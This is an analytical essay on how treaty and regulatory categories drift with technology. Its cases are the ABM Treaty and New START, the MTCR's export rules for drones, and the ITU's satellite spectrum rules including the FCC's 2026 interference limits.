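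Nunn also had considerable leverage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* reported his warning that, if the White House persisted, he would demand the entire negotiating record of Reagan's new treaty on intermediate-range missiles before supporting it. The Democratic-controlled Foreign Relations Committee rejected the reinterpretation in a 106-page report, according to the Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*. In 1988 the Senate approved the missile treaty on condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate understood it at ratification. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

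The argument affected what engineers could test. At a White House meeting in 1987, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, complained that the Delta 181 experiment, originally designed as an interception, had been "redesigned to miss", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Nitze wrote in *Broad Interpretation* that the experiment would test only sensors.

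The broad reading would have allowed less than its supporters hoped. Sofaer pointed out in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View* that it helped only with devices based on other physical principles. Many of the programme's planned tests involved kinetic kill vehicles, which destroy a warhead by hitting it. The broad reading would help these only if the government could show that they were not "missiles". The treaty also did not define what counted as a component based on other physical principles, so the broad reading still left the problem of how to classify the weapons.

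The dispute also damaged negotiations on offensive weapons. Nazarkin (2024), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, writes that missile defence was the main reason the Geneva summit of 1985 and the Reykjavik summit of 1986 produced no agreement. He adds that the two sides had completely reversed their positions on defences since they first discussed them in 1964.

### Drawing a line between theatre and strategic defences

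The next problem came from a more ordinary technology, defences against aircraft and short-range missiles. The treaty allowed these as long as neither side gave them the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles" or tested them "in an ABM mode", but it defined neither term. In practice the parties treated the missiles covered by their 1972 agreement on offensive weapons as strategic, including a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km.

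By the 1990s both countries had retired their older submarine missiles, while China had a land-based missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 km. Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had made the United States want better theatre defences, which protect troops and allies in a region. Under the old threshold of 1,400 km, a defence against the CSS-2 would count as strategic. This is another case of drift, because a threshold that had once identified strategic missiles now also covered many non-strategic ones.

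The Clinton administration raised the problem in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1993. It wanted a dividing line that left its new theatre defences outside the treaty, while Russia wanted one that brought the most capable of them under it, and each side chose numerical limits to suit its aim.

| | First American proposal | Russian proposal | Agreements of September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
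| Fastest target allowed in a test | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest range of the target | No limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Speed of the interceptor | No limit | 3 km/s | No limit, but different rules above 3 km/s |

The American figure fell between the speed of the CSS-2, about 5 km/s, and that of modern strategic missiles, at least 7 km/s. The Russian limit on interceptors would have allowed the Army's main theatre system, at about 2.8 km/s, but ruled out two Navy options, at between 4 and 4.8 km/s.

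The two sides also disagreed about how to judge a system's capability. The United States wanted to rely on tests, which the other side could observe. Russia objected that an interceptor might be able to hit a strategic missile even if it had never been tested against one. Russia's concern was closer to the treaty's purpose, but untested capability is much harder to verify than the speed of test targets.

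Under the 1997 agreements, systems with interceptors slower than 3 km/s were outside the treaty if they kept to the limits on targets. Faster systems had to keep to the same limits and could not have interceptors in space, but each country would decide for itself whether they complied. The parties therefore settled the easy cases but left open the status of the fast interceptors that Russia feared most.

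The agreements never took effect. President Clinton promised to submit them to the Senate after the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on offensive weapons. The parliament approved it in 2000, but on the condition that it would take effect only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements, according to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. Republicans in Congress did not want to prolong the ABM Treaty, and START II never took effect either.

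### Why the United States left

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Finke quotes him as saying that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Bush also referred to changes since the Soviet collapse.

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites the ABM Treaty as an agreement that worked for a time before technology or changing politics undid it. The evidence points mostly to politics. In 2004 the United States began to place interceptor missiles in silos in Alaska, supported by radars. Article II had listed these components in 1972, so classifying them did not require Agreed Statement D. The treaty's terms prohibited the system because of its location and what it defended. Better sensors and guidance made such a defence more plausible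 than in 1972, but they did not make its components harder to classify under the treaty.

Some American officials had also wanted to be rid of the treaty before any new weapon was in dispute. Hildreth (1987), in *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty*, records that in February 1982, a year before Reagan announced the SDI, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told a congressional panel that he was sorry the treaty did not expire.

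### New START and the weapons of 2018

New START came into force on 5 February 2011, after the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and to 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties counted the warheads actually on board each missile. They counted each heavy bomber with nuclear equipment as one warhead, according to the Atomic Archive's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START)*, even though a B-52 can carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles. They presumably accepted this crude proxy because bombers are slow, visible and poor weapons for a surprise attack.

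New START's limits applied to intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. Article V allowed each side to modernise its forces. If one side believed that a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging, it could raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The clause did not define a new kind of arm, require the other side to stop work on it, or specify what would happen if the two disagreed.

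The United States had its own reason to want a weak clause, since it was developing long-range weapons with conventional warheads. When the Senate approved the treaty, it recorded its understanding that future non-nuclear systems outside the existing definitions would not count as new kinds of strategic arms.

In March 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons, which he described as a response to American missile defences and to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Russia classified three of them as follows.

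| Weapon | What it is | Russia's position on New START |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A glider that a ballistic missile carries up to very high speed and that then manoeuvres towards its target | Covered |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and a range of thousands of kilometres | Not covered |
| Burevestnik | A ground-launched, nuclear-powered cruise missile with a nuclear warhead and a very long range | Not covered |

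Avangard could have caused a dispute, because the treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, and a glider does not. But Russia put it on an existing type of intercontinental missile that already counted under the treaty. Russia showed the weapon to American inspectors in November 2019 and put it into service the next month. This concession was small, since an old missile with a new warhead counted the same toward the limit as before.

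New START's existing limits did not cover Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik, because neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber. Russian officials said that such weapons had nothing to do with the treaty's categories, while American officials thought that they would be new kinds of strategic arms. Russia was right about the treaty's wording, but the American view is more persuasive given its purpose, which was to limit nuclear weapons that can cross an ocean to destroy a city. Article V was written for this situation, but it gave the United States only the right to raise the matter for discussion.

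### What the commission did

The Bilateral Consultative Commission worked well on technical matters. In February 2012, for instance, its *Agreement Number 2* set how much flight-test data the parties would exchange for missile launches. But the commission reached no agreement on Poseidon or Burevestnik. In 2021 the two governments used their one option to extend the treaty, for five years, without settling the question.

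The commission last met in October 2021. Russia called off a session planned for late 2022, after relations had collapsed over the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, accusing the United States of failing to comply, but said it would still respect the numerical limits. Putin announced successful tests of both weapons in October 2025, but neither appears to have been in service when the treaty expired.

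New START expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months later no talks were under way, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

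Russia blames the United States for the end of New START. Gennady Gatilov, its envoy in Geneva, told the Russian state agency Sputnik in July that the treaty had lapsed because Washington wanted to be free to use its spare capacity for more weapons (Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026)). In September he said that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered any new talks, according to Fenin (2026), in *Атомный разрыв*. These are one side's claims, but the second shows that the 1985 dispute has returned, now with no treaty in force to interpret. In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this agreement did not limit any weapon (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

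### What a promise to talk was worth

Neither clause alone preserved its bargain, but the ABM Treaty's was much stronger because new defences stayed prohibited if talks failed. Under Agreed Statement D, a party needed the other's agreement to deploy one. McFarlane accepted this even while he argued for freedom to test. Under Article V of New START, a party needed the other's agreement to restrict a new weapon, so Russia could go on developing Poseidon while the two sides disagreed. The same difference decided the tribes' case against Kalshi, where federal law prohibited unauthorised casino-style games.

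Even the stronger default, a ban on deployment unless the parties amended the treaty, was open to dispute. The minority staff thought that the Soviet Union might claim a right to deploy new defences at fixed sites on land after discussion alone, because Agreed Statement D mentioned both "discussion" and "agreement" and did not explicitly repeat the ban. A sentence stating that neither side could deploy such a system before the treaty was amended would have ruled out that claim. A sentence on testing would have prevented the 1985 dispute, but the Soviet delegation had apparently refused to sign one.

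The ABM Treaty's commission could also solve problems when both governments wanted a solution. In 1978 it agreed a definition of testing "in an ABM mode", which remains classified, and in 1997, after almost four years of work, it agreed a line between theatre defences and the systems the treaty limited. Reviews in 1977 and 1982 changed nothing, since both sides were content with the treaty or at least proposed no amendments. The United States had stated in 1972 that failure to agree on more complete offensive limits within five years could be grounds for withdrawal, but it remained in the treaty when that period passed without an agreement.

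Changed interests did more than technology to end both treaties. The United States came to care more about small attacks from new enemies than about its bargain with Moscow. New START expired while its parties were on opposite sides of a war and Washington wanted a treaty that included China. The new Russian weapons mattered mainly because they made the Americans see less value in renewing a treaty that did not cover those weapons. A better clause on new weapons might have removed that objection, but it could not have made either government want to stay.

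## Armed drones and the missile export rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement, unlike the ABM Treaty and New START, which were binding treaties that the US Senate had approved. The United States and six allies announced it in April 1987, and its members, now 35 governments, promise to follow common guidelines when deciding whether to export missiles and unmanned aircraft. The United States wanted to sell more large armed drones but could not persuade every other member to change the guidelines, so it changed how it applied them in 2020 and again in 2025.

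### Limits sized for a crude nuclear bomb

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) want to slow the spread of systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its guidelines sort controlled goods into two categories. Category I, the stricter one, includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems, whatever the buyer wants them for, and approve them "only on rare occasions". Until further notice, they do not export factories for Category I systems. Category II includes unmanned aircraft that can fly 300 km but carry less, and members have more freedom to approve those.

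According to the MTCR's handbook (2017), members make joint decisions by consensus, but each government licenses its own exports. The guidelines leave the licensing decision to its "sole and sovereign judgement". Members also follow a "no undercut" policy, under which they all refuse an export that any one of them has refused. Otherwise one member might make a sale that another had turned down.

The payload and range thresholds in Category I are both proxies. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by Tom Karako of the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints Richard Speier's account of their origin. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group took the weight from an estimate by an employee of a nuclear weapons laboratory, who thought the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group took the distance from the map of Korea, the most compact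 region where it expected such missiles to spread. A commander there would want to keep missiles well behind the front line and still reach targets well beyond it.

### Why a Reaper counted as a missile

The guidelines apply to delivery systems "other than manned aircraft", so they do not cover fighter jets, whatever their payload. The definition of Category I, however, names reconnaissance drones and target drones alongside cruise missiles. This probably seemed a natural distinction in 1987, but manufacturers later learned to build unmanned aircraft that could fly all day, carry heavy weapons and return to base.

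One of these is the MQ-9A Reaper, which the American company General Atomics makes. The US Air Force lists its payload as about 1,700 kg and its range as about 1,850 km.

| Test | Threshold | Reaper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | At least 300 km | About 1,850 km | Category I if it also meets the payload test |
| Payload | At least 500 kg | About 1,700 kg | Category I |
| Speed (American rule from 2020) | Below 800 km/h | Below 500 km/h | The United States treats it as Category II |

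A Reaper cannot carry its heaviest load over its longest range, but both limits are high enough that it can easily carry 500 kg for 300 km. The Missile Technology Control Regime measures range as a one-way flight, so it does not matter that a Reaper normally returns to base.

This is an example of drift. The working group set its numerical thresholds to cover missiles that could carry a crude nuclear bomb, and thirty years later the same thresholds also covered slow surveillance aircraft. The problem arose because drones had grown, but the United States responded by reclassifying them.

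### From a failed amendment to a national rule

The United States raised the issue with the other members in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed treating drones slower than 800 km/h, other than cruise missiles, as if they were in Category II. Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible, described the talks in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020). The members discussed the idea for more than two years, including at five meetings of technical experts and two full plenaries. The United States lowered its proposed threshold to 700 km/h, which left a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and excluded drones designed for stealth, but it still did not get consensus. Ford complained of "foot-dragging by some" and remarked that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block any reform, presumably a reference to Russia, which is a member.

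On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would use its "national discretion" to treat selected slower Category I drones as Category II (Ortagus 2020, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*). For these drones, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The speed limit was 800 km/h, higher than the 700 km/h the United States had offered in the talks. Ford thought the lower limit unnecessary because the national policy did not apply to cruise missiles. The governments that held out therefore got a looser American rule than the one they had refused, although it applied only to American exporters.

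Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines. He wrote that the presumption of denial can be overcome, just as a prosecutor can overcome the presumption of innocence, and that members who treated it as a prohibition had misread the text. The guidelines do allow exceptions. But a court sets aside the presumption of innocence on the evidence in one trial, while Ford's policy set aside the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft. A policy meant partly to win back market share is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines' phrase "only on rare occasions."

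President Biden kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025, shortly before he left office, his administration told officials to be more flexible in reviewing exports case by case (Wilson and Swope 2025, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*). Karako notes that this guidance covered missiles as well as drones but kept the strong presumption of denial.

The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. An official said the aim was for American companies to lead the drone market and stop leaving it to Turkish and Chinese companies (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The department added that the MTCR remained an important part of American security policy.

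The 2025 reading has less support in the text than the 2020 one. Ford could point to the word "presumption" to defend the 2020 reading, but the guidelines exempt only crewed aircraft, which excludes drones. The best defence of the 2025 reading is the clause on sovereign judgement. No outside body could test that defence, because members had signed nothing that a court could enforce. The Senate had not approved the regime as a treaty, so no senator had the leverage that Sam Nunn had when Reagan reinterpreted the ABM Treaty. The State Department sent a note to the relevant congressional committees twelve days before the announcement.

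### Sales since the change

Saudi Arabia was expected to be the first to benefit. Reuters reported that the new policy cleared the way for the kingdom to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, which it had requested that spring. By November 2025 it was negotiating for up to 130 of the newer MQ-9B and up to 200 Gambits, drones meant to fight alongside crewed aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*. The Gambits matter to how the rule is read because Ford had promised in 2020 that "advanced" unmanned combat aircraft would stay under the presumption of denial, and the 2025 policy, as the State Department described it, makes no such exception.

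It is hard to tell how many sales the change caused. General Atomics had signed $12 billion in MQ-9B deals by July 2026, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*, but that total appears to include contracts from before the change, such as Qatar's order of May 2025, worth about $2 billion (Breaking Defense, 2025). Germany ordered eight MQ-9Bs in January 2026 (GA-ASI, *Germany Buys Eight MQ-9B SeaGuardian RPA Through NSPA*, 2026), but it belongs to the regime, and the United States had sold it Category I drones before.

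China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites press and expert reports that China has exported Category I drones. From 18 November 2026, China tightened its own export rules on some higher-risk drone equipment and simplified them for products now common in civilian use, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The new rules use different proxies from the MTCR's, such as how many hours a drone can stay in the air and whether it can spray large amounts of aerosol.

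### Whether the rule had handed the market to China

Ford and Karako both argue that the old rule was self-defeating, because when members held back, non-members sold drones to the same buyers. Chinese drones come without the conditions that the United States attaches to its sales, such as checks on how the buyer uses them. The Washington Institute (2025) blames a strict American reading of the rule for letting China and Turkey expand their sales and influence in the Middle East and Africa. Karako adds that American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries.

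There is a good case that the missile export thresholds no longer served their purpose. Accurate guidance has made drones and missiles useful without nuclear warheads, so a country that wants them is not necessarily seeking nuclear weapons. Two RAND studies, from 2014 and 2018, also played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles.

The evidence about lost sales is weaker. Karako blames the MTCR for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, far below the Category I threshold, so the presumption of denial would not have applied to a similar American drone. Turkey is also a member of the regime. Separately, Washington kept large drones from Kyiv because it feared Russia would capture the technology. The argument fits larger aircraft better, such as Turkey's Akinci,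 which exceeds both limits and which Saudi Arabia agreed to buy in 2023.

Sources differ on which countries export the most drones. In CSIS's discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025), Kari Bingen named China, Turkey and Iran as the leading exporters of armed drones. Udinmwen's *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (2026) cites data from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI in which the United States and Iran together accounted for 86% of military drone exports. Most of the American drones went to Ukraine, which had not been getting large ones, so the SIPRI figures are probably a poor guide to the market that the MTCR restricted.

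Ford also concluded more generally that rules based on fixed technical parameters become outdated. He preferred norms that describe harmful effects, as American diplomats had tried to write for cyberspace. Yet his own solution was another fixed parameter, a speed threshold of 800 km/h, and the United States stopped relying on it five years later. Speed is also becoming a poorer guide to danger, because a slow aircraft can threaten distant targets if it carries long-range missiles. In February 2026 General Atomics announced that it was adapting the MQ-9B to carry long-range weapons (GA-ASI (2026)).

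### The same argument for other weapons

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise relaxing it for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, because armies were increasingly using those in ordinary war too. Karako now makes a similar argument, and wants the United States to presume approval, not denial, when close allies ask for long-range missiles or help building them. A bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for NATO members and certain other allies. In August 2026 a White House strategy left room to loosen American limits on missile technology further for the closest allies, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

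Other governments could use the same reasoning. Russia, for example, could classify a conventionally armed ballistic missile as artillery and sell it under its artillery rules, citing its own sovereign judgement. The United States could object, but it would have to explain why its own judgement about drones deserved more respect. Allies had already objected to an earlier US drone policy, according to Shephard's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Imitation would also be hard to detect because, as Ford himself complained, members disclose little about when they set the presumption aside.

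Karako replies that treating drones like fighter jets does not mean selling them without limits, because the United States restricts fighter sales on grounds such as human rights and the security of the technology. This is a fair answer about American sales, but each exporter writes its own rules for fighters, and the MTCR was useful because its members had agreed on common rules.

The ban on exporting factories may be the first part of that common rule to weaken. In January 2026 General Atomics signed a memorandum with Calidus, a company in Abu Dhabi, to jointly produce MQ-9Bs and Gambits in the United Arab Emirates, including airframe manufacturing and final assembly (GA-ASI (2026)). In 2020 Ford had promised that the United States would keep refusing to transfer production facilities for Category I drones. If Washington now regards the MQ-9B as an aircraft, it could argue that the ban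 does not apply to a plant that builds it.

The Emirates are not a member of the regime. In 2018 one of their officials told the Congressional Research Service that the country needed no policy on exporting such drones because it did not make them, although press reports had named it as an exporter. The memorandum is not yet a contract. American law would let Washington veto the resale of any MQ-9B built in the Emirates, but it would be much harder to control what Emirati engineers later designed with the skills they gained.

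## Radio spectrum and services that changed category

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had no deadline for revisiting their 1987 limits, and a single objector could block a change. Governments that share the radio spectrum, by contrast, meet every three to four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference to revise the Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications. Recent conferences have had to decide what to do about satellite dishes that move, constellations of thousands of satellites, and phones that connect directly to a satellite.

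### Services, bands and rights

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other. According to the ITU's *Overview of the Radio Regulations*, the treaty therefore allocates frequency bands to types of radio service, sets technical limits for stations, and sets rules for how governments notify and coordinate the frequencies they use. The fixed service links stations that do not move, such as relay towers. The mobile service covers phones, vehicles and ships, and the broadcasting service covers radio and television. Each has a satellite version. The fixed-satellite service links satellites with ground stations at given positions, and the mobile-satellite service links satellites with stations that move.

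Services often share a band, and the treaty ranks them. A secondary service must not cause harmful interference to a primary one and has no right to protection from interference by the primary service. The table of allocations lists primary services in capitals. In the entry for 29.9 to 30 GHz, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reproduced in a proposal for the 2023 conference, "FIXED-SATELLITE" and "MOBILE-SATELLITE" are primary and "Earth exploration-satellite" is secondary.

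A government may license a station that does not fit the international table of frequency allocations, including one for a use that nobody anticipated. Under No. 4.4 of the Radio Regulations, such a station must not cause harmful interference to stations that do fit the table and cannot claim protection from interference they cause.

Under the ITU's rules, governments should settle the general scope of a conference's agenda four to six years ahead, and the ITU Council fixes the final version two years ahead. The changes that governments agreed in Dubai in late 2023 took effect on 1 January 2025.

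### Fixed dishes that began to move

A dish on a house and a dish on a ship can use the same satellite in the same way, but only the dish on the house stays in one place. Once manufacturers could build antennas that stay locked on a satellite while a ship rolls or an aircraft turns, companies wanted to use them in the fixed-satellite bands, because the mobile-satellite bands were becoming crowded. These terminals fit both categories, since they used satellites of the fixed-satellite service but moved like terminals of the mobile-satellite service.

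The difference matters to other users of the band because a government can check that a dish on a roof does not disturb a nearby relay tower, while a dish on a ship may pass many towers in several countries.

The conferences dealt with this overlap one band at a time. For terminals that use low-orbit satellites, an ITU document prepared for the 2023 conference gave two options: change nothing, or add to the table a footnote referring to a resolution that set conditions. The conference added the footnote, as earlier conferences had for other bands. The term "fixed-satellite" stayed in the table with the same meaning, and the footnote allowed "earth stations in motion" under those conditions.

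| Conference | Terminals admitted to fixed-satellite bands | Bands (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | On ships, using geostationary satellites | 5.925–6.425 and 14–14.5 |
| 2015 | In motion, using geostationary satellites | 19.7–20.2 and 29.5–30 |
| 2019 | In motion, using geostationary satellites | 17.7–19.7 and 27.5–29.5 |
| 2023 | On ships and aircraft, using geostationary satellites | 12.75–13.25 |
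| 2023 | On ships and aircraft, using low-orbit satellites | Parts of 17.7–20.2 and 27.5–30 |

In the preamble to the ITU's *Resolution 156 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023), delegates acknowledged "some regulatory ambiguity" in an older footnote on the subject. They wrote a rule for the new terminals without deciding what the footnote had meant, which avoided an argument over whether anyone had already broken it.

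Satellite companies, airlines and shipping lines gained a large market, while the burden fell on existing users of the bands. Operators of ground networks had to rely on the conditions in the resolutions. The 12.75–13.25 GHz band was part of a 1988 plan that reserved satellite capacity for individual countries, according to the ITU's *Resolution 121 (WRC-23)* (2023). The burden was probably modest, since governments extended the arrangement at three conferences in a row. They will consider two more bands, between 47.2 and 51.4 GHz, in 2027. They will also consider how to stop people from using low-orbit terminals in countries that have not authorised them, a problem that arises because people can easily carry portable terminals across borders.

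### A power limit written for satellites that did not exist

A geostationary satellite circles above the equator once per rotation of the Earth, so it appears fixed in the sky and a dish can point at it permanently. A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in minutes. When it passes between a dish and the geostationary satellite, its signal can overwhelm the geostationary satellite's signal.

According to the ITU's *Space services*, Article 22 of the Radio Regulations forbids low-orbit systems to cause "unacceptable interference" to geostationary networks that provide fixed or broadcasting services. That phrase is hard to apply, so in 1997 governments adopted provisional limits on a measurable proxy, the equivalent power flux-density (EPFD), and made them final in 2000. An operator that stays within the limits generally counts as having met the wider duty. The limits therefore protected geostationary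 networks from interference and made it hard to bring a complaint against a low-orbit operator that complied.

EPFD measures how much stray signal reaches a dish that is pointing at a geostationary satellite:

EPFD = 10 log₁₀ Σ [ P × Gₜ / (4πd²) × Gᵣ / Gₘₐₓ ]

The sum has one term for each low-orbit satellite in view. P is the satellite's transmitting power, Gₜ is how strongly its antenna concentrates that power towards the dish, and d is its distance from the dish. The last fraction is the dish's sensitivity in the direction of the low satellite, divided by its sensitivity straight ahead. The fraction equals 1 when the low satellite is exactly in front of the geostationary one and is close to 0 when the low satellite is well off to the side.

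The treaty sets a series of limits for a 60 cm dish at 10.7 to 11.7 GHz, measured in any 40 kHz of the band.

| Share of the time | EPFD must not exceed | In watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −174 dB(W/m²) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 99% | −170.8 dB(W/m²) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 99.73% | −165.3 dB(W/m²) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100% | −160 dB(W/m²) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The last row is the absolute ceiling, 10⁻¹⁶ watts per square metre. The 90% limit in the first row is 25 times stricter, and it constrains a constellation that is always overhead. Suppose a low-orbit satellite's signal reaches the ground at 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts per square metre, and the dish is a thousand times less sensitive in the satellite's direction than straight ahead. The satellite then contributes 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, or −174 dB, which just meets the 90% limit. If eight such satellites serve the area at once, the total is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about −165 dB,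 which is still below the ceiling but breaks the 90% limit.

Operators such as SpaceX, whose Starlink network provides broadband from low orbit, therefore use fewer satellites than they could. According to an FCC proposal in the Federal Register (2025), they comply by transmitting at lower power, switching off satellites that come too near the geostationary arc, limiting how many serve one place at a time, and avoiding satellites low on the horizon. They must do this everywhere on Earth, even where no geostationary customer has a dish.

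The equivalent power flux density (EPFD) limits are a case of drift, because they still apply to the systems they name, but governments derived them from designs that existed only on paper in the 1990s. The FCC, which has taken the low-orbit companies' side, compares the limits with the protection that geostationary operators give one another. In one band, international rules treat interference between two geostationary satellites as negligible once they are six degrees apart. Matching the protection the EPFD limits provide would require a separation of at least 25 degrees. By that measure the limits are several times stricter than they need to be, although the estimate comes from a single American study.

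The 2019 conference wrote new rules for higher frequencies, between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. These capped the loss of service that a geostationary network could suffer, instead of the power that reached the ground. In 2023 ten countries in the Americas, including the United States, proposed putting the older power limits on the 2027 agenda. The conference declined and asked only for technical studies "without any regulatory consequences".

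### The United States changes its own rule

SpaceX petitioned the FCC in August 2024. The FCC opened a review in April 2025, then gave SpaceX a waiver in January 2026 and Amazon a similar one in February. It voted unanimously on 30 April 2026 to replace the limits within the United States. Most of the new rules, set out in the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), took effect on 13 July.

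Operators of low-orbit and geostationary satellites must now negotiate in good faith over interference. If they do not agree, a low-orbit system may reduce the data a geostationary link carries by at most 3% on average and increase the time the link is unavailable by at most 0.1 percentage points. It must also keep its transmissions at least three degrees away from the geostationary arc. Links that cannot adjust their data rate to conditions have a separate limit. The FCC expects low-orbit systems to gain between 100% and 700% in capacity over a given area, because up to eight satellites could serve an area that one serves now.

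The new test is closer to what the parties cared about, which is whether customers still get their service, but it is harder to check because it depends on simulating many links rather than on a single figure. The old limits were not simple to check either, since the ITU's software assumes an operator always picks the worst-placed satellite.

The geostationary operators SES and Eutelsat objected. SES said the change could strand its investments, and the FCC replied that SES had offered no economic evidence. Eutelsat argued that an average could hide a customer losing over 13% of capacity for about 15 minutes a day. The FCC thought this would require an unlikely combination of full demand on both networks and a poorly chosen dish. The unavailability limit could also, in principle, let a link that now fails for 53 minutes a year fail for nearly nine hours more, although customers who need very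 reliable links usually have larger dishes that pick up less interference from the side.

The best evidence for the change comes from five test campaigns in which SpaceX ran eight satellites at once near ordinary geostationary dishes. Average data loss was well under 3%. SpaceX stood to gain from the result, and critics noted that the tests covered only one of the two bands, did not span a full year of rain, and used dishes at the centre of the geostationary beam, where the wanted signal is strongest. But none of the critics submitted their own measurements. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the band SpaceX tested, while the evidence for the other band comes mostly from simulations.

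It is weaker still on combined effects, because the FCC declined to cap the total interference from several constellations. The number of satellites in orbit could grow greatly. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved a SpaceX plan for one million satellites, though that network is for computing and not mainly for broadband (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*).

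Unlike the American reading of the drone rules, this departure has a clear basis in the text. Article 22 lets operators exceed the limits "on the territory of any country whose administration has so agreed". The FCC maintains that modern satellites can aim narrow beams precisely enough to keep neighbouring countries within the limits. The old limits still apply in any country whose government has not agreed to exceed them. Many countries copy ITU rules straight into their domestic law, according to *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026), a think-tank paper that favours reform.

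### Phones that connect to satellites

Mobile phone companies use bands that governments planned for networks of masts on the ground. Satellite phones were special handsets that used separate mobile-satellite bands. Companies have since built satellites that can connect to ordinary phones on the phone company's own frequencies. In a presentation, Mario Maniewicz, the director of the ITU's radio bureau, noted that customers can keep the phones they have, but that the satellites may interfere with ground networks across a border or in a neighbouring band (Maniewicz 2025).

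Direct-to-device service, which connects satellites to ordinary phones, falls into a gap in the table of frequency allocations because the phone is in the mobile service and the satellite is not. PolicyTracker's *Satellite Services*, a specialist research page, describes it as "not catered for" in international rules. Companies therefore operate under No. 4.4 of the Radio Regulations, with no right to protection from interference. De Looper (2026), in *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules*, calls this an experimental rule, but No. 4.4 sets no time limit. Several satellite systems also rely on it for links between satellites, according to an ITU (2025) briefing.

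Satellite service to mobile phones gives people in remote areas coverage, and phone companies can offer it without building masts. The risk falls on ground networks across the border, which have priority on paper, but whose operators must first find out that a satellite is causing their dropped calls. Satellite companies also take a risk by spending heavily on a service that must stop if it causes harmful interference.

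The ITU's *Resolution 253 (WRC-23)* (2023) ordered studies of possible mobile-satellite allocations between about 694 MHz and 2.7 GHz, but the 2023 conference made no such allocations. IAFI's *Updates to the Working Document Towards Draft CPM Text* (2026), which the Indian industry foundation sent to the working group, lists two options that the 2027 conference may choose between for each band, no change or a secondary allocation. A secondary allocation would give the service a recognised place in the table, but a satellite company still could not demand protection from ground networks. In a dispute with one, its position would be much the same as under No. 4.4.

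### What a fixed timetable achieves and costs

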